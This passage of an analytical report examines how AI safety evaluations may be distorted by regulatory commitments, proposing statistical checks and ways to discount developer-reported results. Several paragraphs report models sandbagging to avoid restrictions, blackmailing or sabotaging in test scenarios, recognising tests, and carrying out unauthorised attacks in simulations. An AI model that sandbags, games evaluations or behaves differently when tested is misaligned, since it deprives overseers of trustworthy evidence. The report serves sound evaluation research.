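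The Code also creates a weak form of advance registration. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market and give the AI Office access within five business days. The Office should therefore know the developer's thresholds about a week before release, but by then the developer has probably seen most of the scores.

The ten-year rule covers descriptions and results, which an evaluator cannot retest as they could a saved model. Outsiders also see much less than the AI Office, because the Code only requires signatories to publish summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

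SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but this may not cover a test log that was never part of one. The law's 30-day deadline for publishing framework changes helps date a threshold, but not the tests.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office first used its power to request information in late August 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August.

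The 24th is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests the same day. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published on the weekend of 29–30 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions that post and a Commission statement of 1 September. A researcher relying only on press reports could therefore date the same event to any of several days.

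Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models and how they monitor the models after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. These last two questions bear most directly on the reliability of evaluations, since the answers could show whether developers quietly fix more of the problems outsiders find than the public record suggests. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their duties under the Act, which include evaluation.

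More than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq say the requests concerned copyright and training data, while The Star and Borak say they also covered safety. None of the accounts mentions a request for test logs or snapshots, but they describe the questions only in outline.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. The recipients may therefore have been the companies the AI Office knew least about, so comparing them later with the others would have the same weakness as comparing signatories with Meta. The request also adds another date to consider for each recipient. A misleading answer to a formal request can bring a fine, so a company may describe its tests more carefully in its reply than it did in earlier informal discussions.

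## How to test whether a commitment influenced a result

Good records show which results came after a commitment, but not whether the commitment influenced them. Researchers can compare results on published and unseen tests, count results around a threshold, compare results for risks a rule covers with those for risks it omits, have someone else repeat a test, or try harder to bring out a dangerous ability. Each check can detect a different distortion, but none proves by itself that a commitment caused it, because developers had commercial reasons to want good results before any law applied.

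### Held-out tests

A good way to make a held-out test is to write a large set of items, publish a random half and keep the other half secret so the developer cannot train on it. The two halves then differ in difficulty only by chance, and a model that has become safer in general should improve on both. Researchers have used similar logic to compare state school tests with a national one, and cars' emissions in the laboratory with their emissions on the road.

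Suppose that before a commitment, a developer's model complies with 12 percent of the harmful requests in each half. Afterwards, its new model complies with 4 percent of the published requests and 9 percent of the unseen ones:

(12 − 4) − (12 − 9) = 5 points

Five of the eight points of improvement are therefore specific to the published test. Whether this could be chance depends on the number of items. If each of the four rates comes from n independent items, the standard error of the 5-point estimate is

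√[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.09 × 0.91) / n]

With 400 items per measurement, the standard error is about 2.9 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 10.6 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,600 items, the standard error is about 1.4 points and the interval runs from 2.2 to 7.8, which is strong evidence of a real gap. These calculations assume that the items are independent, and ten rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than ten different requests.

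Training can improve a model's result on one safety test without improving its result on another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on simple examples of good behaviour in similar situations cut the rate to 15 percent, examples that included ethical reasoning cut it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of those cut it to about 1 percent. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. A system card that reported only the original test would have shown misbehaviour falling by about 95 percent.

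When the researchers instead trained the model to give users advice about ethical dilemmas, it improved about as much on the original test and did better on the audit. The study was about training methods and did not examine the effect of any law.

The answer depends partly on how closely the unseen items resemble the published ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI led to different behaviour on tests close to the training material, but the difference disappeared on more distant tests. A genuine improvement can therefore also fade on distant tests, so an unseen test that is very different from the published one can make it look like tuning. An unseen test that only rewords the published items can miss tuning, because a tuned model may do well on both. A model that recognises when it is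 being tested could also behave equally well on published and unseen items.

Most other recent evidence comes from tests of general ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8 percent on the original tasks to 62.5 percent on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the modified tasks may be harder, so the drops can't be attributed to tuning alone.

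A model's output is more telling when it includes information found only in the test. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden marking rules. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

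The same study tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. ERNIE 5.5 Flash reproduced 96 percent of the problems in one programming test, with their solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong across 20 tests, its average score fell from 85 to 69 percent, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This adjustment probably lowers the score too much, because the model might have solved some of the problems without having seen them.

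Test items can also get into training data by accident. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that 28 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, overlapped with a large collection of web text ending in 2022. Developers can remove such items, but they may miss some. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the developers of a family of open models, describes a search of all their training data for passages that matched test items. The search could not find paraphrased or translated items.

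Using new test questions reduces the problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could reconstruct parts of test questions that they should not have been able to infer from the rest. The models succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with public ones.

Leaks of dangerous-capability tests usually work against the developer. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test looks more dangerous than it is, which a developer near a threshold wants to avoid. But if a list of harmful requests leaks, the model can learn to refuse exactly those requests and look safer than it is. To link the gap to a commitment, researchers also have to measure it in earlier years. If the developer's results already showed a 5-point gap between 2023 and 2024, a 2026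 law is unlikely to be the cause.

### Results gathering near a threshold

Incentive theory predicts that some results will cluster just on the safe side of a threshold. A density test checks for this by estimating how closely results are packed on each side. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) describes a method that fits a separate smooth curve to the results on each side and compares the curves' heights at the threshold. Without manipulation or selection, the heights should be about the same.

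In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) applied this method to drug trials. They converted each trial's p-value to a z-score, which measures the drug's apparent effect relative to the noise. A z-score above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and companies generally need significant results to get a drug approved. The sample included 3,953 results from phase II trials, which are usually small, and 3,664 from phase III trials, which matter most for approval.

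The researchers found no spike of results just above 1.96. But in phase III trials by smaller companies, the density of results jumped at 1.96 and stayed high beyond it, which suggests that some companies did not report insignificant results. Trials by the ten largest companies showed no significant jump. An earlier version of the paper, *P-hacking in clinical trials* (2019), explains how to distinguish a spike from a lasting jump. If companies had altered insignificant results to put them just above 1.96, the density should have dropped again at somewhat higher values, so the researchers also tested for a drop at 2.01 and 2.46.

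Another suspicious pattern had a mostly innocent explanation. Among company-sponsored trials, 71 percent of phase III results were significant, compared with 46 percent in phase II. Companies tend to continue with drugs that did well in phase II, which accounted for about half of the difference overall and almost all of it for the ten largest companies. AI developers likewise shelve some models that fail early tests, so the results of released models could cluster on the safe side of a threshold even if every result is accurate.

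Advance registration may also matter. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) found a significant jump at the 5 percent threshold among trials that sponsors had not preregistered.

Results can form a smooth curve even when developers report them selectively. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) shows that the evidence depends on how people select their results. A developer that repeats a test only when the first run fails creates a jump at the threshold, but one that always makes five runs and reports the lowest result may leave no trace, because its results can look exactly like honestly reported results from safer models.

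Under Faridani's assumptions, the second kind of selection is undetectable if the models' true rates vary enough. With k independent runs, it is sufficient that this variation includes a normally distributed part with a variance at least 1 − 1/k times that of the noise. For five runs with a standard error of 3 points each, as in the earlier example, the required standard deviation is

3 × √(1 − 1/5) ≈ 2.7 points

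Ordinary differences between AI models could easily be that large. In simulations that started with 5,000 p-values each, *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) also found that tests were much less likely to detect p-hacking when researchers always reported their smallest p-value than when they stopped searching once they reached the significance threshold.

AI researchers have few results for testing whether scores cluster on the safe side of a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 training operations, the computing threshold in SB 53, by the end of 2028. Only a few are likely to have evaluation results close to any particular safety threshold. If four did, and each result was equally likely to fall on either side, all four would be on the safe side one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time. Even that pattern would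 miss the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. Researchers could pool several tests per model, but results from the same model are not independent.

Developers' thresholds also differ, and many are written descriptions rather than numerical scores. A developer that sets its own threshold can place it just above a score it already knows, which would produce the same clustering. No published study appears to have used a density test on AI safety evaluations.

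### Covered and uncovered risks

A commitment gives developers more reason to change results for the risks it names than for other risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, for example, but not advice that worsens a user's eating disorder. If results for both risks would have changed by the same amount without the law, the difference between their actual changes is an estimate of the law's effect.

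That effect includes any real improvement in safety as well as influence. Researchers can separate the two by adding a held-out test for each risk. In this invented example, every rate starts at 12 percent, and the figures for weapons are the same as in the earlier example:

| Requests | Fall on published test | Fall on unseen test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help (covered) | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
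| Dangerous dieting advice (not covered) | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point |

On the published test, the rate for weapons fell by 4 points more than the rate for dieting. On the unseen test, both fell by the same amount, so the law does not seem to have made the model safer, and the whole 4-point difference appears to be influence on the published result. However, this estimate combines eight measurements of 1,600 items each, which gives it a standard error of about 2.1 points and leaves it just short of the usual standard of significance. Reducing the error to 1.4 points would take about 3,400 items per measurement.

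Developers may focus on a covered risk for reasons unrelated to the law. After AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, for example, companies had good reason to work on hacking risks whatever SB 53 required. If they moved staff away from uncovered risks, a comparison of covered and uncovered risks would exaggerate the law's effect. If they trained their models to be more cautious about everything, results for both kinds of risk would improve, and the comparison would understate the law's effect. A risk that SB 53 omits may also fall under another rule.

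The best support for this check comes from other fields. German banks gave lower risk estimates when those estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. Adda and colleagues found the jump at 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, in trials' main outcomes, which matter most for approval, but not in secondary outcomes. No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI evaluations.

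### Independent retesting

In an independent retest, another team tests the same snapshot of the model. The model itself can't have changed, so any difference in results comes from chance or from how the two teams tested it. Ideally, the retesters randomly choose which results to check and give no advance notice, so the developer cannot change the model's filters or prepare it for the test.

A retest can reveal that a developer reported its most favourable run. In the earlier example, the lowest of five runs averaged 16.5 percent for a model with a true rate of 20 percent. A single retest would score at or below the reported result about one time in six, so retesting one model would prove little. Over ten such models, the retests would average 3.5 points higher than the reported results, with a standard error of about 1.1. That difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

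The main difficulty is that honest teams use different methods. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested it matched American models only two months old.

CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of difficult science questions, and reproduced the company's result. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed mainly because of which tests they chose. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on the science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI had committed to its overall set of tests in advance, so it did not choose tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

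CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes this to differences in the model's instructions, the software around it and how much text it may process. A gap between a government's score and a developer's therefore often has causes other than dishonesty.

This case is only indirect evidence about safety tests, because DeepSeek wanted high scores, whereas a developer facing a danger threshold wants low ones. CAISI also had unusually easy access because DeepSeek publishes its models for download. Closed models are harder to retest without notice because government testers depend on voluntary cooperation. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes such cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI.

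Many government findings don't directly contradict a developer's result. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This was a new evaluation, so it does not show whether OpenAI had understated one of its own results.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. That would contradict a developer only if the developer had claimed that its safeguards had no weaknesses. A retest could allow a closer comparison by measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and checking the result against the developer's own estimate. AISI found that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort as the other.

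Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to differences between British and American testing methods. The objection is reasonable, although a developer could use it to dismiss any unwelcome result. One solution is to also retest models from before the commitment. Suppose a government team scored the older models 2 points higher than their developers had, and the newer models 7 points higher. A constant difference in method could explain only 2 of the 7 points. The other 5 might come from the commitment's influence, or the newer models might be harder to test and the government team might have improved faster than the developers' teams.

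### Elicitation checks

Evaluators can check for under-elicitation by giving the model more attempts, better tools or further training and seeing whether its score rises. If it does, the first result was not an upper limit on what the model could do in real use.

Suppose a developer's framework requires safeguards above a threshold of 60 percent, and the model's first test gives 50. If more attempts and better tools raise the score to 65, the model was already above the threshold, and the developer would have failed to apply the required safeguards. If the score stays near 50 after a serious effort, the first result is more credible.

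Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two ways a test can underestimate a model's capabilities. The testers may be less capable than the people who would misuse the model, which an outsider can judge by comparing the two groups' skills and available time. Or the model may fail to show what it can do, perhaps because it is sandbagging or has learned to avoid harmful tasks.

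Further training can help with the second problem. Testers train the model on some dangerous tasks, rewarding good performance, and then measure it on others. If the training tasks are too similar to the test, the model may learn a new skill, and the higher score will not show what it could do before. If they are too different, a model that sandbags only on the test may keep sandbagging. Further training also works poorly when people can't demonstrate or recognise the best approach. In one test of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate people could have made them perform worse.

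Redwood Research suggests looking for other signs of sandbagging, such as a score below the trend for similar models, or a model that fails easy tasks while solving harder ones. At the time, it considered models barely able to reason about deceiving testers this way. Apollo Research later found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed to avoid restrictions, which suggests that evaluators can no longer assume models are this limited.

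A higher score on a second test does not explain why the first was low. The developer may have run out of time, or better tools may have appeared since. To judge the original test fairly, a retester should use only methods that were available when the developer ran it.

Comparing how much effort the developer put into different tests may be more informative. If a developer gave its model many attempts and good tools on a programming test that it used in advertising, but one attempt and no tools on a hacking test with legal consequences, its choices favoured a low hacking score. To link the difference in effort to a commitment, researchers would have to show that it appeared or grew after the developer signed. Evaluators already use elicitation (methods for drawing out a model's abilities), but no published study appears to have made that comparison.

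### Access to models and records

Anyone who can use a released model can run a held-out test on it. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions, so researchers can't rely on them being unseen after the first use. Researchers also need the older model for comparison, which the developer may have withdrawn.

Outsiders can use published results to look for clustering or to compare risks the commitment covers with risks it doesn't, but only a regulator can compel a developer to hand over runs it did not publish. Testers also need legal power to test a closed model's exact snapshot without notice, or to remove its filters or train it further if the developer refuses. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations, but California's officials cannot.

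| Check | Influence it can reveal | Main alternative explanation | Use on AI | Access that only a regulator can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Tuning the model to published items | Accidental leaks; poorly matched items | Yes, mostly on general ability | Withdrawn models |
| Results near a threshold | Repeating tests until one passes; hiding failures | Shelving models that fail; stopping work once a model passes | None found | Unpublished runs |
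| Covered and uncovered risks | Distortion specific to the named risks, if combined with held-out tests | Other reasons to focus on those risks | None found | Unpublished results |
| Independent retest | Reporting the best run; favourable test settings | Different testing methods | Yes, but not as unannounced checks on legally required results | Exact snapshots of closed models, without notice |
| Elicitation check | Too little testing effort; a model that holds back | Better tools since the first test; training that teaches new skills | Yes, but not to compare before and after a commitment | Closed models without filters, and the ability to train them further |

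## How much weight to give a result that may be influenced

Readers of a system card can rarely run these checks, and a regulator may have to act before anyone finishes them. Both still have to decide how much a reassuring result should change their minds. It is better to change how much weight they give the score as evidence than to adjust the score itself. For example, adding 5 points to every dangerous-capability score that a developer reports under SB 53 would turn an honestly reported 57 into a failing 62 if the threshold were 60, and would make an honestly reported failure look worse than it was.

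The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports the claim that a model is safe. It is the probability of getting that report if the model is safe, divided by the probability of getting the same report if it is not. Multiplying the odds of safety before seeing the report by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

### Favourable and unfavourable reports

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model would get a favourable report 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent of the time (all these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of a favourable report is

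0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

The odds of safety rise from 1 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82 percent.

Now suppose that influence turns 40 percent of the reports that would have been unfavourable into favourable ones. Safe models would have had unfavourable reports 10 percent of the time, so 4 of those 10 points move across and their favourable share rises to 94 percent. For unsafe models, 32 of 80 points move, and the favourable share rises from 20 to 52 percent:

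0.94 / 0.52 ≈ 1.8

The same favourable report now raises the probability of safety to only 64 percent. But no amount of influence makes a favourable report evidence of danger. If influence turned every unfavourable report into a favourable one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate would stay at 50 percent.

Influence makes unfavourable reports rarer, but it gives readers no reason to discount the ones they see. Without influence, safe models receive an unfavourable report 10 percent of the time and unsafe models 80 percent of the time. With influence, the figures fall to 6 and 48 percent. In both cases, unsafe models are eight times as likely as safe ones to receive an unfavourable report, so seeing one lowers the probability that the model is safe to 11 percent.

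This result assumes that influence only makes reports more favourable, and that it turns the same share of unfavourable reports into favourable ones for safe and unsafe models. The second assumption might be wrong if developers mostly change results that only just cross the threshold, since false alarms about safe models probably tend to be close calls. If influence changed 60 percent of unfavourable reports for safe models and 30 percent for unsafe ones, an unfavourable report would be 14 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, and a favourable report would raise the probability of safety to 69 percent.

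### Precautionary classifications

Developers sometimes claim a higher risk level than the evidence shows, as OpenAI may have done when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Suppose a developer turns 20 percent of otherwise favourable results into unfavourable ones and never does the reverse. Safe models then get unfavourable reports 28 percent of the time and unsafe models 84 percent. An unfavourable report is therefore only 3 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, and the probability that the model is safe after such a report is 25 percent instead of 11 percent. A favourable report is still 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one.

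If both kinds of influence operate at these rates, favourable and unfavourable reports both become weaker evidence. A favourable report raises the probability of safety to 61 percent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 32 percent.

Caution does less damage when developers apply it mainly to unsafe models. If a developer reclassified half of the favourable results for unsafe models but only a tenth of those for safe ones, a favourable report would have a likelihood ratio of 8.1 and would raise the probability of safety to 89 percent. This could happen if the developer reserves precautionary ratings for ambiguous results, because unsafe models that pass a test often pass it narrowly.

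Readers can correct for some of this influence. When a developer says that a classification is precautionary and publishes the scores behind it, readers can judge the model by those scores. They can't correct for influence on a favourable report when the developer has kept the less favourable runs private.

### Estimating the influenced share

The 40 percent in the example is the share of reports that would have been unfavourable but came out favourable. No published study appears to have measured this share for AI evaluations, but independent retests could be used to estimate it. Suppose retesters find ten models over a threshold, and the developers had reported three of them as under it. The estimated share is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 65 percent. Chance also produces disagreements, especially near the threshold, so the retesters should check how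 often they find a model under the threshold when its developer had reported it as over.

Held-out tests can provide a similar count if researchers know how many of the models that fail on the unseen items passed on the published ones. The gap in scores between published and unseen items, such as the 5 points in the earlier example, does not by itself show how many reports changed from unfavourable to favourable.

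Figures from other industries are easier to find but harder to apply. Gujarat's old system rated as compliant at least 52 of every 59 plants that exceeded the limit for airborne particles, or about 88 percent. The estimates from German banks and European carmakers are averages, and converting them into a similar share would require knowing how many results were near a threshold.

The table shows how the conclusion changes with the influenced share, for a reader who starts out thinking the model is 50 percent likely to be safe and for one who starts at 90 percent.

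| Influenced share | Likelihood ratio of a favourable report | Probability of safety, starting from 50% | Probability of safety, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 76% | 97% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 72% | 96% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 64% | 94% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 59% | 93% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 91% |

For a developer that tests its own models, an influenced share of 10 to 60 percent seems reasonable, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. Starting from even odds, a favourable report would raise the probability of safety to between 59 and 76 percent. If a regulator required 80 percent confidence, one favourable report would not be enough anywhere in that range. If it required 70 percent, one report would be enough only if the influenced share was below about 25 percent, so the regulator would have good reason to pay for retests.

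The last column changes less, but at an influenced share of 40 percent, the remaining chance that the model is unsafe is 5.8 percent, more than double the 2.4 percent without influence. A regulator might care a great deal about that difference if the risk is mass casualties.

### What studies of drug company sponsorship found

Medicine has the most evidence on whether results favour whoever pays for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

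| Comparison of sponsored with other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the 2012 edition put the figure at 32 percent, so the estimate has been fairly stable. It may not hold in every field, since the same paper counts eleven studies of sponsorship in surgery, and only five found a significant association.

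The results on harms are the closest parallel to tests of dangerous capabilities, but they are also the weakest. Their confidence interval allows for sponsored studies being anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results on harms. The last row shows that sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often, which suggests that readers of a system card should look at the scores before the developer's summary of them.

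Converting a risk ratio into an influenced share requires an assumption about how many of the other studies were favourable. If 60 percent were, a ratio of 1.27 implies that 76 percent of sponsored studies were favourable. Unfavourable results would fall from 40 to 24 percent, a reduction of about 40 percent, which is the influenced share. The same ratio gives an influenced share of 27 percent if half of the other studies were favourable, and 63 percent if 70 percent were. These figures are probably too high because they count the whole difference as distortion, when some of it may come from companies choosing to test products they expect to succeed.

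Smaller samples can give more extreme answers. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study of research on milk, soft drinks and juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the 19 others. Chance would rarely produce such a split, but 16 studies are too few to establish the influenced share of 100 percent that it implies if taken literally.

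Researchers disagree about whether to give a trial less weight because of its sponsor. Cochrane's reviewers found that sponsored trials did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment). They concluded that the standard checks miss some industry bias. This supports treating sponsorship as a separate warning sign.

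Sterne (2013) argues in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* that funding source should not be a standard item in the tool. He says that skilled professionals usually run company trials, and that there is little evidence that their methods are worse or that fraud is more common. The problems come mainly from what companies choose to compare the drug with and from outcomes and whole studies they don't report, and marking down the published trials doesn't recover the missing results.

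His main example is VIGOR, a trial funded by Merck that compared its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had five times the heart attack risk of those on naproxen. The published paper presented this as a sign that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. By then the fivefold figure had been public for years. A reader who discounted all of the trial's results because Merck had paid for it would have discounted this one, which was the most important and went against Merck's interests.

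Sterne still considers funding vital context and a reason to search harder for unreported results. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* notes that Cochrane was later developing a separate tool for conflicts of interest. It also found that fewer than half of the drug meta-analyses it reviewed in leading journals reported who had funded the trials. For AI, Sterne's argument favours discounting a result according to how it could have been distorted. A regulator would learn less from a "developer-run" label alone than from knowing the number of runs, who chose the settings and which tests went unreported.

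### Adjusting for several biases at once

A likelihood ratio for "favourable" and "unfavourable" reports ignores how far a score is from the threshold. To use the score itself, a reader needs to estimate the size of each bias and the uncertainty about it. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a method for this in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009). They applied it to eight studies of an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to stop them from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial.

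The researchers wrote down the exact question they wanted to answer and described an ideal version of each study. They called differences between the real study and its ideal version internal biases, such as comparing treated women with women from an earlier period. Differences between the ideal study and the question, such as a higher dose, were external biases. For each bias, four assessors then separately marked a range they thought was twice as likely as not to contain the true value.

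For a study with estimate y and standard error s, and a bias with average μ and standard deviation σ, the simplest adjustment is

adjusted estimate = y − μ
adjusted standard error = √(s² + σ²)

Biases that grow with the size of the treatment's effect need a further step, because they multiply the effect instead of adding to it.

Before adjustment, the combined odds ratio was 0.28, meaning the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies by 72 percent. Adjustment changed the odds ratio only slightly, to 0.25, but almost tripled the estimate's variance and widened the 95 percent confidence interval from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56. Using each assessor's judgements alone gave odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31. That agreement is encouraging, though the four assessors also wrote the paper.

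The same steps could apply to an AI developer that reports a score of 50 on a weapons-planning test, with a standard error of 3 and a threshold of 60. If the result is taken at face value, the chance that the true score is above 60 is less than 0.1 percent. If assessors judge that the developer allowed too few attempts, they might estimate that this lowered the score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The adjusted score is then 56, with a standard error of 5.8, and the chance that the true score is above the threshold rises to about 25 percent. Adding 6 points without widening the error would have given only 9 percent. This is another reason to avoid a fixed deduction, which treats the size of the bias as known.

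Turner and colleagues also reject weighting studies by a general quality score, partly because such a score doesn't show which way a study is biased. A developer's grade in a transparency index wouldn't show this either, and nor would a discount. Assessors should judge the biases without being swayed by the result. For AI evaluations, they could record their estimates of bias after the developer publishes its method but before it publishes the score.

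The method doesn't cover selective reporting, which Turner and colleagues say researchers should deal with first. It therefore can't correct a report of only the lowest of five runs unless someone discloses the other four. It also relies heavily on opinion. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes studies that estimated the size of a bias from separate data, including a set of meta-analyses that corrected for a typical overestimate of 30 percent, but notes that such evidence is generally scarce.

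Biases are also likely to be related across studies, which the method ignores. This matters for a system card, because the same team may run every test. In the example with a 40 percent influenced share, a second favourable report on a different test raises the probability of safety from 64 to 77 percent if influence affects each test independently. If instead 40 percent of developers turn every bad result into a favourable one and the rest turn none, the second report raises it only to 68 percent. A third adds nothing, so a regulator would learn more from one report by a different evaluator.

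### Objections to discounting

Discounting every result equally removes the reward for honest testing. A developer that pays for a thorough test and reports everything gets the same 64 percent as one that repeats a test until the model passes, so it has little reason to spend the money.

The remedy is to discount results less when developers can show how they tested. Suppose half of developers have an influenced share of 10 percent and the other half 70 percent, for an average of 40 percent. If readers can't tell the two groups apart, a favourable report from any developer justifies 64 percent confidence in its conclusion. If the careful half register their plans and accept independent retests, their favourable reports justify 76 percent confidence. Readers then know that the remaining developers belong to the worse half, whose favourable reports justify only 56 percent. That gives those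 developers a reason to register too, much as silence becomes suspicious in the disclosure models of Grossman and Milgrom.

The reduction in the influenced share should depend on which distortions the evidence rules out. For example, a registered plan and a retest should justify a smaller reduction if nobody has run a held-out test, because the developer could still have tuned the model to the questions. How much each safeguard reduces influence on AI evaluations is unknown. If assigning evaluators and rechecking their work cut the influenced share by 80 percent, as Gujarat's new system cut false reports of compliance, the share would fall from 40 to 8 percent, and a favourable report would lead to 77 percent.

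Another objection is that developers who know about a discount will skew their results further to offset it. This is a serious problem for fixed adjustments. If a regulator adds 5 points to every risk score, a developer can try to lower its score by 5 more, and an honest developer that doesn't is worse off than before.

Discounting the likelihood ratio reduces a developer's incentive to influence results, but does not remove it. Turning an unfavourable report into a favourable one raises a reader's estimate of safety from 11 to 82 percent without the discount, and from 11 to 64 percent with it. The discount does not reduce the incentive where the score alone determines whether the law requires safeguards, because a favourable score lets the developer avoid them whatever readers believe. Developers may also find new ways to influence results, so regulators would have to keep estimating the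 share of influenced results from new retests.

The last objection is that developers were already under pressure to report good results before they signed commitments, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests. Discounting only results from after a commitment would make the earlier ones look more trustworthy than they were.

The same method should apply to reports from before and after the commitment. If the influenced share was 30 percent before the commitment and 40 percent after it, a favourable report should have led to a probability of 68 percent before and 64 percent after. An uninfluenced report would have led to 82 percent, so the commitment would account for only 4 of the 18 points lost in the later period. If penalties for false statements instead cut the influenced share from 30 to 20 percent, the later report would deserve more weight, and the probability would rise to 72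 percent. In that case, a discount applied only from the day the law took effect would reduce the weight given to results just as they became more reliable.
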